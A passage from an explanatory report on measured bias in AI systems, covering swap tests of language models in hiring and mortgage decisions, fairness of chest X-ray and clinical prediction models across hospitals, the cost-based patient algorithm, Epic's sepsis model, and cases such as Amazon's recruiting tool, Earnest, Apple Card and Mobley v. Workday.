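Roy and colleagues tested for caste bias, which a test based on American racial categories cannot detect. They compared Indian surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, with other Indian surnames and found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting.

Some individual differences were large, however. GPT-OSS-120B gave a complete computing résumé 85 points under both "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy". When two required qualifications were missing, the model gave Duraisamy 78 points and Nadar, a surname the researchers associated with the protected groups, 55. In another case, the surname associated with a protected group scored 23 points higher. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, so it isn't clear how common such differences are.

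Earlier research on India is also mixed. Roy and colleagues cite one study in which models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, and another in which caste-associated names in interview transcripts had no significant effect. Swap tests can work outside the United States, but researchers have to choose the groups and names for each country.

### Mortgage applications

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) changed the applicant's neighbourhood instead of the name. The study used real American mortgage applications from 2023 that lenders had rejected, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. The models received each application twice, once with details of its real neighbourhood and once with those of a mostly White neighbourhood with similar incomes in the same metropolitan area. The prompt gave the percentage of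 minority residents but never the applicant's race.

The researchers tested 8,373 pairs on four small open models. They calculated the gap in rejection rates for three racial or ethnic groups in each of five states, then averaged the 15 gaps.

| | Average extra rejections for minority neighbourhoods |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points |
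| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points |

The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B rejected 54.7 per cent of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0 per cent of the same applications when they came from White neighbourhoods.

Mistral's decisions showed almost no gap between neighbourhoods, but the reasons it gave for them differed. When it rejected both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "other" as a reason 51.3 per cent of the time for the version with the Hispanic neighbourhood and 7.7 per cent of the time for the version with the White one. An applicant who receives that reason doesn't know what to correct or dispute. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, which has extra training in finance, more often cited credit history as a reason for rejecting applicants from minority neighbourhoods in several states, even though the prompt contained no information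 about credit history.

The gaps might be smaller in a real lending system. The prompts lacked credit scores and savings, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood. The prompts also used a chat format that at least three of the models had not been trained on. The study included no large or proprietary models, which lenders are more likely to use.

Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial difference in lending, but they changed only names, used credit files and tested newer models. Any of these choices could explain why the results differ. A lender that tested only names could still miss a bias connected with neighbourhoods.

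### What names reveal

A distinctive name can suggest an applicant's social class as well as race. If an employer believes people called Lakisha usually come from poorer families, prejudice against poor applicants could produce some of the racial gap in callbacks. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this with birth records that gave mothers' education, and found little relation between a name's callback rate and the typical education of mothers who chose it. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in callbacks among names within the same race and gender.

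Those results concern human employers. A language model may have learned other associations from its training text, so researchers have to repeat the check for language models. Vohra and Ravikiran found that leaving out any one name changed their main results by no more than 0.02 standard deviations, so no single name was responsible for them. But this doesn't separate the effect of race from that of class if most of the Black names suggest a lower income.

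Distinctive names also represent only part of a group. Many Black Americans don't have one, but a résumé may still reveal their race through a university or professional society. Removing names would not hide those details.

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models about 10,000 real job applications with names, locations and contact details removed. They counted an applicant as selected if the model scored the applicant at or above its median score. GPT-4o selected 76.6 per cent of Asian applicants, 65.9 per cent of Black applicants and 59.3 per cent of Native American or Alaska Native applicants. In eight of the nine models, the lowest selection rate for any racial group was less than four fifths of the highest, a common warning sign of discrimination in the United States.

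A name test would miss such differences, though some of them may reflect the applicants' qualifications. The researchers work for Eightfold, which makes a competing hiring model, and they reported that that model was the most accurate and the most equal by race.

### When many employers use one model

If employers used GPT-3.5-turbo for a million applications from Black-named candidates, a gap of about two percentage points would mean about 21,200 fewer interviews. The effect on each person depends on how many employers use the same model. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, so someone rejected by one of those companies could still apply to a fairer one.

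Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 5 per cent of qualified applicants. The chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is about one in ten trillion if their mistakes are independent, but one in twenty if they all use one model that gives the same answer every time. Most real cases would fall between these extremes, because employers offer different jobs and write different instructions. The same concern applies to screening software from Workday, which faces an American lawsuit over alleged discrimination.

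A model with no average gap can still do this kind of harm. Nghiem and colleagues cite the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that arbitrary rejection becomes harmful when the same people face it everywhere, whether or not they belong to a particular group. The average gap also understates how many decisions depend on a name. In the test by Gao and colleagues, changing the name altered Llama-3.1-8B's answer in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent, but the gap was only 3 points because many of those changes cancelled out.

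## Medical models tested at hospitals they were not trained on

Swap tests show how a label changes a language model's output, but not how often a model is wrong about real patients. Researchers measure that by comparing predictions with medical records for each group. Michael Colacci, a physician in Toronto, and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of bias in clinical models. Nearly three quarters of the studies reported bias, mostly against disadvantaged groups, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unequal outcomes*.

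The share of all clinical models that are biased may be lower than three quarters, because the review covered only studies that had evaluated bias, and researchers may be more likely to do so when they suspect a problem. For example, if 200 of 1,000 models are biased, and researchers check 60 of the biased models and 20 of the others, three quarters of the models they check will be biased, compared with one fifth of all models.

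"Bias" also means different things in different studies. *Fairness metrics in clinical predictive AI* (2025) found 62 fairness measures across 41 studies, and only one of those measures assessed clinical usefulness. A team that makes ten independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent significance level has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one difference even if none exists. The review by Colacci and colleagues therefore supports the narrower conclusion that researchers who check clinical models for bias usually report some. Nearly two thirds of the studies in that review examined race, but few examined income or language.

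An earlier review, *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2022), found only 12 studies, eight of which reported racial bias. In nine of the 12, researchers tested the model only on data from the same source as its training data.

### Why held-out records are not enough

Developers usually set aside some records before training and test the model on them afterwards, which is called internal validation. External validation uses a different dataset, normally from another hospital.

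Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that leaves a small mark on the image. The mark appears on 90 per cent of images from patients with pneumonia and 10 per cent of the others. A model that detected pneumonia using only the mark would have a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent on held-out images from the same hospital. At a hospital that uses portable machines for half of its patients, whatever their illness, both rates would be 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. If the second hospital used the machines mainly for women, the model would also wrongly flag more healthy women than healthy men.

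Testing the model at a second hospital could reveal the problem, which a larger held-out sample from the first would not. But a poor result doesn't identify the cause, because the second hospital may have different patients or machines, or its staff may define pneumonia differently. A good result there doesn't guarantee one at a third hospital.

### X-ray models that miss illness in some groups

Much of the research on bias in medical models uses chest X-rays, because several hospitals have published large collections of them. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on three collections separately and on all three combined (707,626 images). They measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom a model labels "no finding", meaning healthy.

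In the Boston data, the models underdiagnosed women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Underdiagnosis was more common among Hispanic women than among White women. Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had fewer healthy patients wrongly labelled ill, so the models were more likely to label people in these groups healthy, rather than just being less accurate for them.

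A difference in base rates can produce this pattern. If younger patients are less often ill, and a model can estimate age from the image, it will give them lower risk estimates and miss a larger share of those who are ill. The comparison changed when Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured how often a "no finding" result was wrong. The invented figures below show how both results can be true.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
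|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 700 |
| Ill, but called healthy | 60 (30%) | 105 (15%) |
| Healthy, and called healthy | 640 | 180 |
| Share of "healthy" results that are wrong | 9% | 37% |

An ill younger patient is twice as likely to be missed, yet a "healthy" result is much more reliable for the younger group.

The labels may be biased too. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, so they include any mistakes the radiologists made, and nobody had checked whether the software worked equally well for every group.

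The groups with the highest underdiagnosis rates also varied between collections. In data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), they were men and patients over 80. The test data contained few patients over 80, and the NIH hospital admits people only if they have an illness that its researchers are studying.

### Can a model tell a patient's race?

Radiologists generally believed that an X-ray could not reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from other institutions, the models had an AUC, a measure of how well they rank cases, of 0.91 to 0.99, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

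Gichoya and colleagues tested which features revealed a patient's race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, and the recorded diseases with at most 0.61. In most cases, models could predict race from one ninth of the image almost as well as from the whole. They did better than chance even on images reduced to four by four pixels. Covering one part of the X-ray therefore doesn't prevent a model from predicting race.

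The finding may not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not generalize well to other institutions. The models seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differed between the groups. However, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models could learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

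A model that contains information about race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Researchers have to test separately whether this information is connected with unequal errors.

### 3,456 models from one hospital

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used six collections of chest X-rays to test this connection and whether corrections made at one hospital still worked elsewhere. The table gives the share of images with each label, where the collection includes that label.

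| | Images | No finding | Fluid around the lungs | Enlarged heart | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 20.0% | 14.9% | 3.4% |
| Stanford, California | 222,792 | 10.0% | 38.6% | 12.1% | 8.7% |
| Bethesda, Maryland (NIH) | 112,120 | 53.8% | 11.9% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| Bethesda, Maryland (SIIM) | 11,582 | – | – | – | 28.4% |
| Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 34.9% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
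| Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 41.2% | 7.5% | 22.6% | 0.7% |

The researchers trained 3,456 models on the Boston images, one for each combination of the four labels, four characteristics (age, sex, race, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in the share of ill patients the model missed. With ordinary training, this gap reached 30 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80.

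To measure how much demographic information a model contained, the researchers kept its weights fixed and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from the model's internal features. Models whose features allowed more accurate predictions also tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that predicted "no finding", and 0.59 for sex in models that detected a collapsed lung. This is consistent with models using demographic shortcuts, but a correlation can't establish that the information caused the gap.

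The training methods included ordinary training and five alternatives. One drew training examples more evenly from the groups, and another put more emphasis on the group for which the model did worst. Two others trained the model against a second network that learned to identify the patient's group, so the model had to remove the clues that network used. The fifth averaged the model's weights over training to help it work on new data, and it did not use the groups.

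Several of these methods worked well in Boston. Ordinary models that detected an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults, and some corrected models closed it with a similar AUC. For "no finding", however, models with smaller gaps in missed illness tended to have larger gaps in calibration (the correlation was −0.85 for age). This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that the two measures conflict.

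The team then tested the Boston models on the other five collections. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were not as reliably fairer elsewhere. Among the 16 combinations of label and characteristic, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and positive but below 0.5 in three. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so a hospital could have picked a fair model from the Boston results. For a collapsed lung and the comparison of White men with Black women, it was −0.50, so a hospital that chose the fairest Boston model would tend to get one of the less fair models for its own patients.

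Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race. The results for race, and for race and sex together, therefore come only from tests between these two American sites and do not cover Spain or Vietnam.

### Choosing a model for an unknown hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a model using only the Boston data. In 42 combinations of external collection, label and characteristic, they compared each chosen model with the fairest one available in hindsight. The models that contained the least demographic information came closer to this ideal, on average, than those with the smallest gap in Boston. The training method that did best on average was one of the two that trained a model against a second network.

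The reported p-value for the choice between the two rules, about 10⁻⁹³, greatly overstates the certainty. A rank test comparing 42 results with 42 others cannot produce a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴, so the calculation probably treated 1,000 random resamples of the same results as separate evidence. The rule is a reasonable starting point for a developer with no data from the new hospital, but it doesn't replace a test there.

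Removing demographic information can also remove something medically useful. Sex, for example, affects the risk of breast cancer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that in such cases a model's reliance on sex should match the real effect.

### From Stanford to Boston

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on the Stanford images to predict "no finding" and tested it in Boston. At Stanford, the share of ill patients it called healthy differed by only 0.1 percentage points between women and men, which was not statistically significant. In Boston, that share was 3.2 points higher among women.

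They separated the new gap into the old one and the change for each sex:

gap in Boston = gap at Stanford + change for women − change for men

The rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, meaning the model missed 39 more of every 1,000 ill women and 8 more of every 1,000 ill men. With the published figures, the formula gives −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0, not 3.2. Rounding may explain the difference, or the −0.1 may have the wrong sign, since +0.1 would give 3.2.

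The result is consistent with Asiaee and Aryan's proof that equalized odds still holds when only the base rates change. If only the base rates had differed, the model would have missed the same share of ill women in Boston as at Stanford, but the share was 3.9 points higher in Boston.

Figures from the two collections suggest two possible changes, in the angle of the images and the mix of illnesses. At Stanford, 85.5 per cent of the images are frontal views, compared with 64.5 per cent in Boston, where more are taken from the side. Fluid around the lungs appears in about 43 per cent of the Stanford images with a finding, but 33 per cent of those in Boston. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that ill patients whom models wrongly called healthy were less likely than other ill patients to have this fluid. Models could therefore miss more cases at a hospital where it makes up less of the illness.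 That could explain why the rate rose for both sexes, but not why it rose more for women, unless the mix changed more for them.

Using statistical tests, the researchers found differences between the collections in both labels and images. In a separate check, they selected test images so that disease was equally common in every combination of age and race. Some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained, so unequal disease rates cannot explain all of the unfairness.

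*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, attributes the larger gap mainly to an increase in underdiagnosis among women. If that is correct, more images of ill women from the new hospital might help more than further adjustment on the Stanford data.

A small hospital may have too few patients to detect such a gap. If a model misses 20 per cent of ill men and 23.2 per cent of ill women, the hospital would need about 2,600 ill patients of each sex for an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

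### Foundation models for X-rays

A medical foundation model learns general patterns from a large collection of images, sometimes with their written reports, and developers then use it for many tasks. Some of these models might be less biased because they don't need disease labels, which may contain human mistakes. But people still write any reports the models learn from.

Ben Glocker of Imperial College London and colleagues used 127,118 images to compare their own model with a foundation model that Google had built from over 800,000 Indian and American chest X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray model analysis reveals race and sex bias* reports that Google's model performed 6.8 to 7.8 per cent worse for women at identifying images with no finding. For Black patients, it was 10.7 to 11.6 per cent worse at detecting fluid around the lungs.

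In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024; journal version March 2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues compared the model CheXzero with three radiologists. CheXzero learned from X-rays and their reports without separate disease labels. On 666 Stanford images, it detected three conditions about as well as the radiologists or better, but its performance differed more between demographic groups than theirs did.

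The comparison with the radiologists separates the difficulty of the images from a problem with the model. If some women's X-rays were harder to read, the radiologists should also have missed more illness in women. But 666 images are very few for comparing small groups. Black women appear in 2.6 per cent of the images in the full Stanford collection. The same share of this sample would be about 17 images, and fewer would show any one disease.

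The researchers also tested CheXzero on 39,053 images from Spain, for which doctors had recorded a much wider range of findings. They examined 48 findings that appeared in more than 100 images each and that the model detected reasonably well. The gap in the rate of missed cases between women and men exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of these findings. The gap between adults under 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 of them.

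The figures for sex are weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose a finding occurs in 50 men and 50 women, and the model misses a quarter of cases in both groups on average. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than 5 percentage points between their miss rates over half the time. Chance would affect findings with thousands of images much less, so the count of 31 is hard to interpret without knowing how many images each finding had.

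The largest gap between the sexes was 24.1 points, for multiple lung nodules, based on 102 images. The published confidence interval runs from 22.5 to 26.0 points, but with so few images the real uncertainty must be more than 10 points in either direction. The age gaps are larger and appear in almost every finding, so the overall pattern is less likely to be due to chance, though some age groups may also have been very small.

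### A failed test in kidney disease

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, reports a larger failure. Eniolade trained five types of model to identify chronic kidney disease from the records of patients at a hospital in Vellore, India. The whole dataset had 400 patients, 62.5 per cent of whom had the disease. On the 61 held-out patients, all five models ranked every patient with the disease above every patient without it, an AUC of 1.00. On 97 patients in Boston, of whom 23.7 per cent had the disease, their AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.58, about as good as guessing.

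This was not a fair test of the models. Seven of their 24 inputs were missing from the Boston records, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian data. The Boston patients came from a small demonstration dataset meant for software development and teaching. Eniolade calls the work a stress test, not formal external validation.

The inputs may also have been mismatched. Eniolade decided which Boston patients had kidney disease using a formula based on creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. Creatinine was also one of the models' inputs, so sorting the patients by creatinine alone should have ranked them well. Yet the models did little better than chance.

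The models' calibration errors ranged from 0.68 to 0.76, where 0 is perfect. A model that gave every patient a 100 per cent probability of disease would score 0.76 in this sample, because 76 per cent of the patients did not have it. Most of the models seem to have come close to doing that. This failure could come from missing or incompatible inputs as easily as from a difference between Indian and American patients. The test does show that a perfect internal result does not reveal either problem.

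### How often researchers test elsewhere

External validation remains uncommon in some areas of medicine. The 2025 review *Are Machine Learning methods effective in detecting undiagnosed atrial fibrillation* covers models that search medical records for signs of an irregular heartbeat. Only four of the 16 studies it reviewed included external validation. Nine had problems with how they selected patients, such as using a single centre or leaving out people with incomplete records. Excluding incomplete records can hide a model's errors for patients who rarely see a doctor.

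Hospitals may not need to train language models on local data before using them, but they still need to test them on their own patients. The 2026 review *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology* rated all 36 of its studies at high risk of bias, which here means that flaws in a study's design could distort its results. Most used patients from one centre without external validation, fewer than 100 cases, or artificial material such as exam questions. Most also did not report calibration, so a hospital could not tell from them whether a model's risk estimates would be accurate for its patients.

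## What has been found in systems that hospitals and companies use

A test on stored patient records measures a model's errors, but the consequences depend on what staff do with its output. One hospital might treat a risk score as a suggestion, while another uses the same score to decide who gets a nurse. Records from a working system can show whom the organisation helped or turned away, and how often staff overruled the model. They also reflect everything about the people involved, whereas a swap test changes only one detail. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that most aspects of ethnicity are harder to change than a name, so experiments can underestimate discrimination.

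Outside researchers rarely get a large system's training data, training target or prediction method, because most such systems are proprietary. Without these details, researchers can only guess why a disparity arises, as Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) observe in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. A company that treats the details as trade secrets has little reason to release them, since a published disparity could lead to a lawsuit.

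Even a company that shares its records may not have the outcomes needed to check its model. An employer knows how the people it hired performed, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. If its model rejects good applicants from one group, its records won't show the mistake. A system in use can also change the outcome it predicts. A patient who gets antibiotics because of an alert may never develop sepsis, and the alert will then look like a false alarm.

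### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so commercial algorithms help choose the patients. By industry estimates, organisations apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had its scores, its inputs, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' later health and costs. The main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured. If a patient's risk was above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically identified them for the programme. It asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th percentile.

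The algorithm used one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. It did not use race, but at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Counts of diagnoses could be misleading if doctors diagnosed one group more readily, so the researchers also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

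The algorithm predicted costs almost equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of predicted risk, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The bias arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had fewer inpatient operations and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Like the insurer in the earlier calculation, the hospital used a good prediction of the wrong quantity, in its case cost instead of illness.

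A comparison of average scores would not have shown the bias. Black patients had a slightly higher average score than White patients, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th, and their costs were 12 per cent higher, but they had 58 per cent more chronic illnesses.

To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next two patients to be exchanged were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. These figures are the percentage of selected patients who are Black, not the percentage of Black patients who receive help, as the paper's abstract says. The calculation used illnesses recorded during the year the algorithm was meant to predict, so no algorithm could have made exactly these choices in advance.

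The researchers then trained new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest, changing only the label, which is the quantity a model predicts. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top 3 per cent of patients when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The model that predicted illnesses was worse at finding expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the model that predicted cost.

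The algorithm's developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. A new version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced this difference by 84 per cent.

Doctors could have corrected the original scores, because they made most of the enrolment decisions and could see the patients' records. The table compares the patients they enrolled, 1.3 per cent of the sample, with groups of the same size chosen in other ways.

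| How patients are chosen | Share who are Black | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The doctors enrolled only slightly more Black patients than random selection among patients with similar scores would have. They may not have been free to choose among all of these patients, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which clinic a patient attended.

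The study shows who would have received a place, but not how much anyone's health suffered without one. Its data are also more than ten years old. In June 2026, Obermeyer discussed bias in patient management and the industry's progress since the study on KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* Measuring that progress would require repeating the study's comparison of scores with patients' health for the algorithms that hospitals use now.

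### A sepsis model that worked better at some hospitals than others

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent evaluation of the model using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. They found an AUC of 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported.

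Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 per cent, although it issued alerts in 18 per cent of all stays, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Roughly 6,900 stays therefore had an alert, but only 843 of them, about one in eight, involved sepsis. The alerts also added little to what staff already knew, since only about 7 per cent of the patients with sepsis were people whom the model flagged and clinicians had missed.

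Epic and the researchers disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. The researchers used criteria from American public health and insurance agencies, while Epic relied on billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, but calls a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could flag sepsis after a doctor already suspected it.

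Both problems can occur without any difference between demographic groups. A model that predicts billing codes well can still predict the onset of sepsis poorly for both men and women. The 2026 paper *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest AUC matches the result of the evaluation that excluded predictions made after staff began planning treatment, so differences in method probably explain some of this range.

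Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can train it further on their own records. By August 2025, organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version in live use at four health systems, with 227,091 patient encounters, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Each system had first trained the model on local records.

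| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version outperformed the first at every site. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. But the hospitals could not share a cutoff, because the score that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. The model also did worse at the two sites that consisted only of specialist referral hospitals. Wong and colleagues suggest that these sites had more complicated patients, and more who developed sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict.

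Excluding some sepsis cases made the results look better than they are. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, 69.9 per cent of cases remained, and the model caught 60 per cent of those, or 42 per cent of all cases.

Wong and colleagues also compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The model's accuracy varied with the rate of sepsis in each group, and they found no other major differences. However, their definition of sepsis included only patients who had a culture taken and received antibiotics, so patients with untreated sepsis were counted as not having it. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have sepsis, and clinicians recognise and treat 90 cases in one group and 70 in the other. If the model flags 60 per cent of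 the recognised cases and none of the rest, the measured detection rate is 60 per cent for both groups, although the model detected 54 of the 100 patients with sepsis in the first group and 42 in the second.

MetroHealth recorded sepsis in 1.3 per cent of Black patients and 2.3 per cent of White patients. Age or other illnesses could explain the difference, but the records can't rule out that staff missed more cases among Black patients.

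In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The hospitals had trained it on about 250,000 of their own earlier encounters. Staff did not see its scores, so its alerts could not affect treatment or the recorded outcomes.

The researchers tested the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the definition used for training, the AUC was 0.89 overall, 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients, so the model ranked Black patients slightly more accurately. Untreated cases could have distorted this comparison, as they could have at the other four health systems.

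The two evaluations differ on how much the model seems to depend on clinicians. In the four-site study, AUCs fell by 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers measured performance up to the first sign that staff suspected sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Under the same definition, excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUC. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the smaller drop applies to its own patients. Neither study measured whether the alerts prevented deaths.

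### Amazon, Earnest and the Apple Card

Evidence about business systems comes mostly from journalists, regulators and courts. In 2014, Amazon began building a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Jeffrey Dastin's Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) relied on five people familiar with the project, who said the company realised in 2015 that the tool did not treat men and women equally when rating applicants for technical jobs. Amazon had trained its models on résumés received over ten years, most of them from men.

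Amazon's résumé-screening tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed". Amazon edited the models to ignore particular terms, but could not be sure they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The tool also recommended unqualified people for many kinds of jobs. Amazon disbanded the team working on it by early 2017.

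It isn't clear whether the tool kept anyone from getting a job. Reuters' sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The company did not publish the models or the data, so outside researchers could not check either account.

In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's lending model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in approvals and loan terms. Two people with the same income and payment record could get different terms because former students of one person's college had defaulted more often. The state also alleged that Earnest automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent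 residents, trained models on staff members' discretionary decisions, and failed to test its models for unequal effects. The case settled without a trial, so no court ruled on the allegations.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination in lending decisions for Apple's credit card, whether intentional or through unequal effects. In 2019 a software developer had complained publicly that his credit limit on the card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The department examined lending data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. It concluded that men and women with similar credit characteristics generally received similar outcomes, but criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

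Spouses who share money can still have very different credit records. If a husband holds the mortgage and the credit cards, and his wife is only an additional user of his accounts, a lender may see a long history for him and a short one for her. The inquiry shows why a striking pair of cases is weak evidence about a whole system. It doesn't show that men and women received equal limits on average, because it compared applicants with similar credit histories and so left out any inequality in those histories.

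### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleged that its screening tools discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, as WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports. He said he had been rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the tools. Other applicants later joined the case.

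The main legal question is whether the software had a disparate impact, meaning an unequal effect on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Manasturean explains how courts decide this in *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*. Applicants must first identify a specific practice with a statistically significant effect on a group. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win if they identify an equally useful alternative that affects the group less and the employer refused to adopt it.

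| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The court dismisses claims of intentional discrimination but lets claims of disparate impact continue. |
| 16 May 2025 | It grants preliminary certification, so applicants aged 40 or over across the country can join the age claim. |
| 6 March 2026 | It rules that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law. It dismisses some California claims and one disability claim but allows the applicants to revise them. |
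| June 2026 | It lets the revised California and disability claims continue and dismisses a new claim about Asian American applicants. |

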